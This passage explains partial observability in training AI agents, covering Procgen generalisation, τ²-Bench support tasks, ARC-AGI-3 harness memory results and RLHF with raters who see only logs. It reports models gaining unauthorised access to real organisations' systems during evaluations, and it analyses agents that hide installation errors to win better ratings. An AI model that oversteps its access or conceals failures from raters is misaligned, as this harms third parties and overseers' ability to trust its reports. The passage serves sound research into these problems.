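Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, trains four policies on different random subsets of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. They tested it on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. After training on 200 levels, LEEP did better on new levels than PPO in three games and about equally well in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO got worse at new mazes during training and ended below its untrained starting policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. They call LEEP a crude approximation because four policies can represent only a few of the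 environments that fit the training data.

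## Language-model agents and raters who see only part of the state

AI companies use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming. A model solving a mathematics problem has the whole problem in its input, whereas a walking robot has to infer how slippery the floor is. This training is therefore more like playing Go than treating hospital patients. When the same models repair shared software or help customers, other people hold part of the relevant information. The people who rate a model's work can also lack information, and training may then reward the wrong behaviour.

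### Training with automatic checks

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. At the end, a program compares the answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

The trainer can also give the model the same problem many times. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts and four pass. All sixteen started from the same text, so the passes and failures differ only in what the model wrote, much as two lines of play differ only in their moves when AlphaZero returns to an earlier position. The model's choices depend only on the text and on random numbers, so there is no hidden confounder. As in Go, the single reward at the end leaves a credit assignment problem, but the noise in that reward doesn't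 grow with the length of the answer.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) argues that current reasoning models can automate any field if the underlying model knows enough about it and the field provides an exact measure of correctness. It also describes a training loop, similar to self-play, in which a model invents puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions with a program and trains on the reasoning that worked. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour codes correctly in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark's name.

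Automatic checks can still involve a hidden variable. If the tests for a programming problem expect dates in a format that the problem doesn't mention, a sensible program can fail, and the model can't work out the format by reasoning about the text. A careful designer removes such problems from the training set, but people who ask a model for help rarely check their own requests for missing details.

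### Working for someone else

Suppose a programmer asks a language-model agent that can use software tools to fix a bug in a shared project. The agent hasn't read most of the files, but it can open them, so this part of the state is hidden only until the agent looks. A colleague may change a file after the agent has read it. The agent's copy is then a late observation, and the agent can't update it by remembering its own actions, because someone else made the change. The programmer may also want to keep an odd feature that one customer relies on. This preference isn't in any file, so the agent has to ask, and the programmer may not think of it until the feature is gone.

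*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) models such work as a *decentralised POMDP*, in which two players act on one shared state but each receives only their own observations. In its telephone-support test, the agent can read and change the company's records, while the customer, played by another language model (GPT-4.1), can read and change a phone's settings. On each turn, one of them sends a message or uses a tool.

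A customer who reports that mobile data doesn't work may have a phone in airplane mode, or the company may have roaming switched off for that line. The researchers combined 15 groups of basic faults into 2,285 tasks, but customers make only three kinds of complaint, so each complaint could come from more than 700 combinations of faults on average. The agent has to narrow them down by asking the customer to look at the phone.

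Barres and colleagues tested four models from early 2025 on 114 of these tasks, with four attempts at each. GPT-4.1 succeeded 34% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. Success fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. GPT-4.1 did better on two older tests in which the customer only provides information, succeeding 74% of the time on shop orders and 56% on flights.

In a second version, the agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled the phone itself. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower with a customer than in this version, and that of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, was 25 points lower. The drops reflect how much harder the task becomes when the agent can reach the phone's settings only through another person, who has to understand the request, carry it out and report the result. The summary also made the second version easier by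 listing what counted as success. The settings are unknown at the start of both versions, so the drops don't isolate the effect of hidden state.

In a third version, the agent had a customer but also received the full list of steps that would solve the problem. Both models did better than in the normal version, so working out what was wrong was also part of the difficulty. The models and their scores are now old, but comparing the versions is still a useful way to separate the two problems.

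The simulated customer also sometimes made mistakes, which made success impossible in 6% of the telephone conversations the researchers checked, compared with 12% for shop orders and 13% for flights. Barres and colleagues attribute the improvement to the phone, which limits what the simulated customer can do and report. A real customer has no such limits. The researchers also say their test doesn't properly represent the gap between an expert and a novice, which is a large part of most support work.

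The scoring program, by contrast, has access to the true state. In the telephone tasks, it checks whether the phone works at the end. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes another check in the same benchmark, which compares the final database with the result that the user's intent requires. The program can make this comparison because the designers wrote down the intent before the conversation began. Outside a benchmark, a company usually must rely on what the customer says afterwards.

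### A test or a real system

A realistic test of an agent is designed to look like a real system, so the two are aliased. As in the Tiger problem, acting on the most likely state can be a mistake. Suppose an action earns 1 point in a test but would do 1,000 points of damage in a real system. An agent that is 99% sure it is in a test should still not take the action, because its expected value is about −9 points.

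Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during evaluations. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment online. Anthropic writes that in most cases the models were wrong about whether the environment was real, although one model continued after recognising a real system and another stopped.

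A prompt that describes the environment is one more observation, and like a sensor reading, it can be wrong. An agent that treats the description as certain can't correct it, because it gives every alternative a probability of zero, which the belief update can't raise.

### Visible screens and unknown rules

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 removes most of these difficulties. Its small puzzle games wait for the agent to move and involve no customer or colleague. The agent receives a grid of 64 × 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can take a few actions, such as pressing one of five keys, clicking on a square or undoing the last move. But nobody tells it what the objects are, what the keys do or how to complete a level. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes one game in which small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from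 it.

The games are close to what Ghosh and colleagues call an epistemic POMDP. The agent can see the screen, but many different sets of rules fit what it has seen so far. The games also have a little ordinary hidden state, since the foundation's testing software distinguishes positions by it as well as by the picture. Each game has several levels, and *VISTA* (2026) points out that these share the same basic rules, so an agent has to remember what it worked out on earlier levels.

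An agent's score for a level depends on how many actions it takes:

score = (actions in the human baseline / actions by the agent)²

The score can slightly exceed 100%, and later levels count for more. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Experiments count as actions, so finding out the rules lowers the score, just as listening for the tiger lowers the reward. The agent can undo a move to try two actions from the same position, as AlphaZero does in its search, but here every trial adds to the action count.

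At least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it the first time they encountered it. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.50%.

### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

A language model retains only what its *harness* passes back to it between moves. The harness is the software that gives the model its observations, carries out its actions and controls how much of the past to include in the next input. *PRO-LONG*, which proposes its own harness, describes a trade-off in which preserving more of the past makes the relevant details harder to find.

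In July 2026, OpenAI examined why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still read its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them (*compaction*), the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

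ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses on games it keeps from the public. The Standard harness passes on only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

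| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which left it only its notes, and 99.9% with the harness that preserved its earlier reasoning. Those two scores come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap is 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high one. Astra did almost equally well at every setting when its reasoning was preserved, but its score depended heavily on how much it reasoned when it had only notes. This fits OpenAI's explanation that a model without its past thoughts has to work out the game again on every turn.

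ARC Prize uses the two scores to measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. It provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should succeed under these conditions. The second harness measures how well a model performs with the memory features its provider designed. ARC Prize will publish both scores from now on.

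Both harnesses gave Astra the same games but differed in how much of its own past it could still use, so the gap doesn't prove that the games hid less from it in one test than in the other. ARC Prize changed preserved reasoning and compaction together, as OpenAI had done, so the gap also doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

Memory alone doesn't explain the near-perfect score either. GPT-5.6 Sol had both features in OpenAI's test and reached only 38.3%, on public games that the foundation describes as easier. Astra must have been better at using what it remembered, or better prepared. *ARC-AGI-3* warned that developers could raise their scores by training on many imitation games, and the scores don't rule this out.

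Success on these games is also weak evidence that an agent can solve a problem when the answer isn't in its past observations. An agent with perfect recall would still have to ask the programmer about the odd feature. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the rules never change, and an agent can discover everything it needs by acting. ARC Prize writes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended and don't represent the complexity of the real world, and that it isn't claiming Astra is a general intelligence.

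### When the rater sees only the log

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, the rater who judges the agent may have less information than the agent. The rater compares two attempts at a task and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict how good an attempt is, and the agent then trains to maximise that prediction.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens if the agent sees the full state and the rater sees only part of it. They assume that the rater forms a belief about what happened and works out the average return V under that belief. The probability of preferring the first attempt is then

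P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V₁ − V₂)))

where β measures how consistently the rater picks the attempt that seems better. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. With enough comparisons, it therefore learns how good each attempt looks, and trains the agent to look good.

In one example, an agent installs software and a rater reads the log. The agent first installs a driver, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install a second program, CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also discard error messages during the installation, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5.

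Suppose the installation works half the time. If the log mentions only the driver, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there, worth 1 point, or hid a failure, worth −5. A rater who considers both equally likely values the log at −2. An honest record of a failure is worth −4, so a hidden failure gets a better rating than a reported one even though it is worse. With β at 1, the rater prefers the driver-only log to the honest one 88% of the time. A rater who knew what had happened would prefer the hidden failure only 27% of the time.

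| What the agent does after installing the driver | True average return | Average return as rated |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and discards any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF selects the second policy, although the first is better. More comparisons don't help, because they only bring the learned ratings closer to the rater's own. RLHF selects the honest policy only if the rater's suspicion of a silent log exceeds 5/6 (about 83%).

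A rater who knew the agent's policy would be that suspicious. If the agent always attempts the installation and discards errors, its log is silent only when the installation has failed. The meaning of a silent log therefore depends on the agent's policy, as a reading of 18 did in the heated room. Lang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the rater knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly, but they consider this unrealistic. Their model keeps the rater's belief fixed during training, but in practice, raters who later discovered the failures might become more suspicious.

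### Paying to look successful

Suspicion can cause the opposite problem. In a second example, the agent installs Python, for 1 point, and can then add the NumPy package. A successful installation is normally silent and brings the total to 6 points, while a failure shows up in the log and brings it to 0. The agent can also request a detailed log proving that the installation worked, but the user doesn't want to read it, so the total for a success drops to 5. If half of all installations work, the silent method earns 3 points on average and the detailed one earns 2.5.

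A rater who sees only the message about Python may think it 90% likely that the agent never installed NumPy. The silent method then gets an average rating of 0.75 and the detailed one gets 2.5, so RLHF trains the agent to produce the unwanted log. If the rater is instead 90% sure that silence means success, the agent does best by stopping after Python and letting the rater assume that it finished the job, which earns a rating of 5.5 for 1 point of real value.

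Lang and colleagues call the first of these results *overjustification*. The rater underestimates the agent by less than they would underestimate the truly best policy, but the agent's true return is lower. They call hiding errors *deceptive inflation*, where the agent gets a higher rating than the truly best policy and the rater overestimates it by more. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation and the truly best policy doesn't get the highest rating, any policy that does must show at least one of the two problems.

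The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater who computes averages over every possible course of events, which no real rater does. Lang and colleagues argue that this assumption is generous and that real raters could do at least as badly. Lang and colleagues also don't consider agents that describe their own work to the rater, as language models usually do.

### Tests and possible repairs

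In tests of both examples with a simulated rater, the learned policies almost always switched between behaviours at the predicted levels of suspicion. These tests confirm the calculations but can't measure how real people judge real logs.

Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 papers on language models, one by Wen and others and one by Denison and others. They describe these as detailed evidence of deceptive behaviour after training on feedback from people who saw only part of the work or had limited time. Limited time is a slightly different problem, because the evidence is available but the rater can't get through it, though the effect on training may be similar. Lang and colleagues also mention an older case in which raters misjudged the movement of a simulated robot hand.

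One fix is to tell the learning algorithm what the rater can see and believe. In the simulations, this led to the best policy in three of four cases, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck. It failed in the CUDA example above, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors. The rater's choices therefore determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. The algorithm can then overvalue success with errors discarded, so the agent keeps hiding its failures. Outside a simulation, the designer would also have to know what each rater believes, though small mistakes about this do little harm when the rater's choices leave no such ambiguity.

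Raters could instead question the agent about what they can't see. This works only if they can find out what the agent actually knows, which Lang and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. A cheaper compromise is to combine many ratings based on the log with a few from people who inspect the whole system.

In the CUDA example, a program could test whether CUDA works, so hiding an error would no longer improve the score. But if the program tested nothing else, a hidden failure and a reported one would score the same, and the agent would have no reason to tell the user what went wrong.
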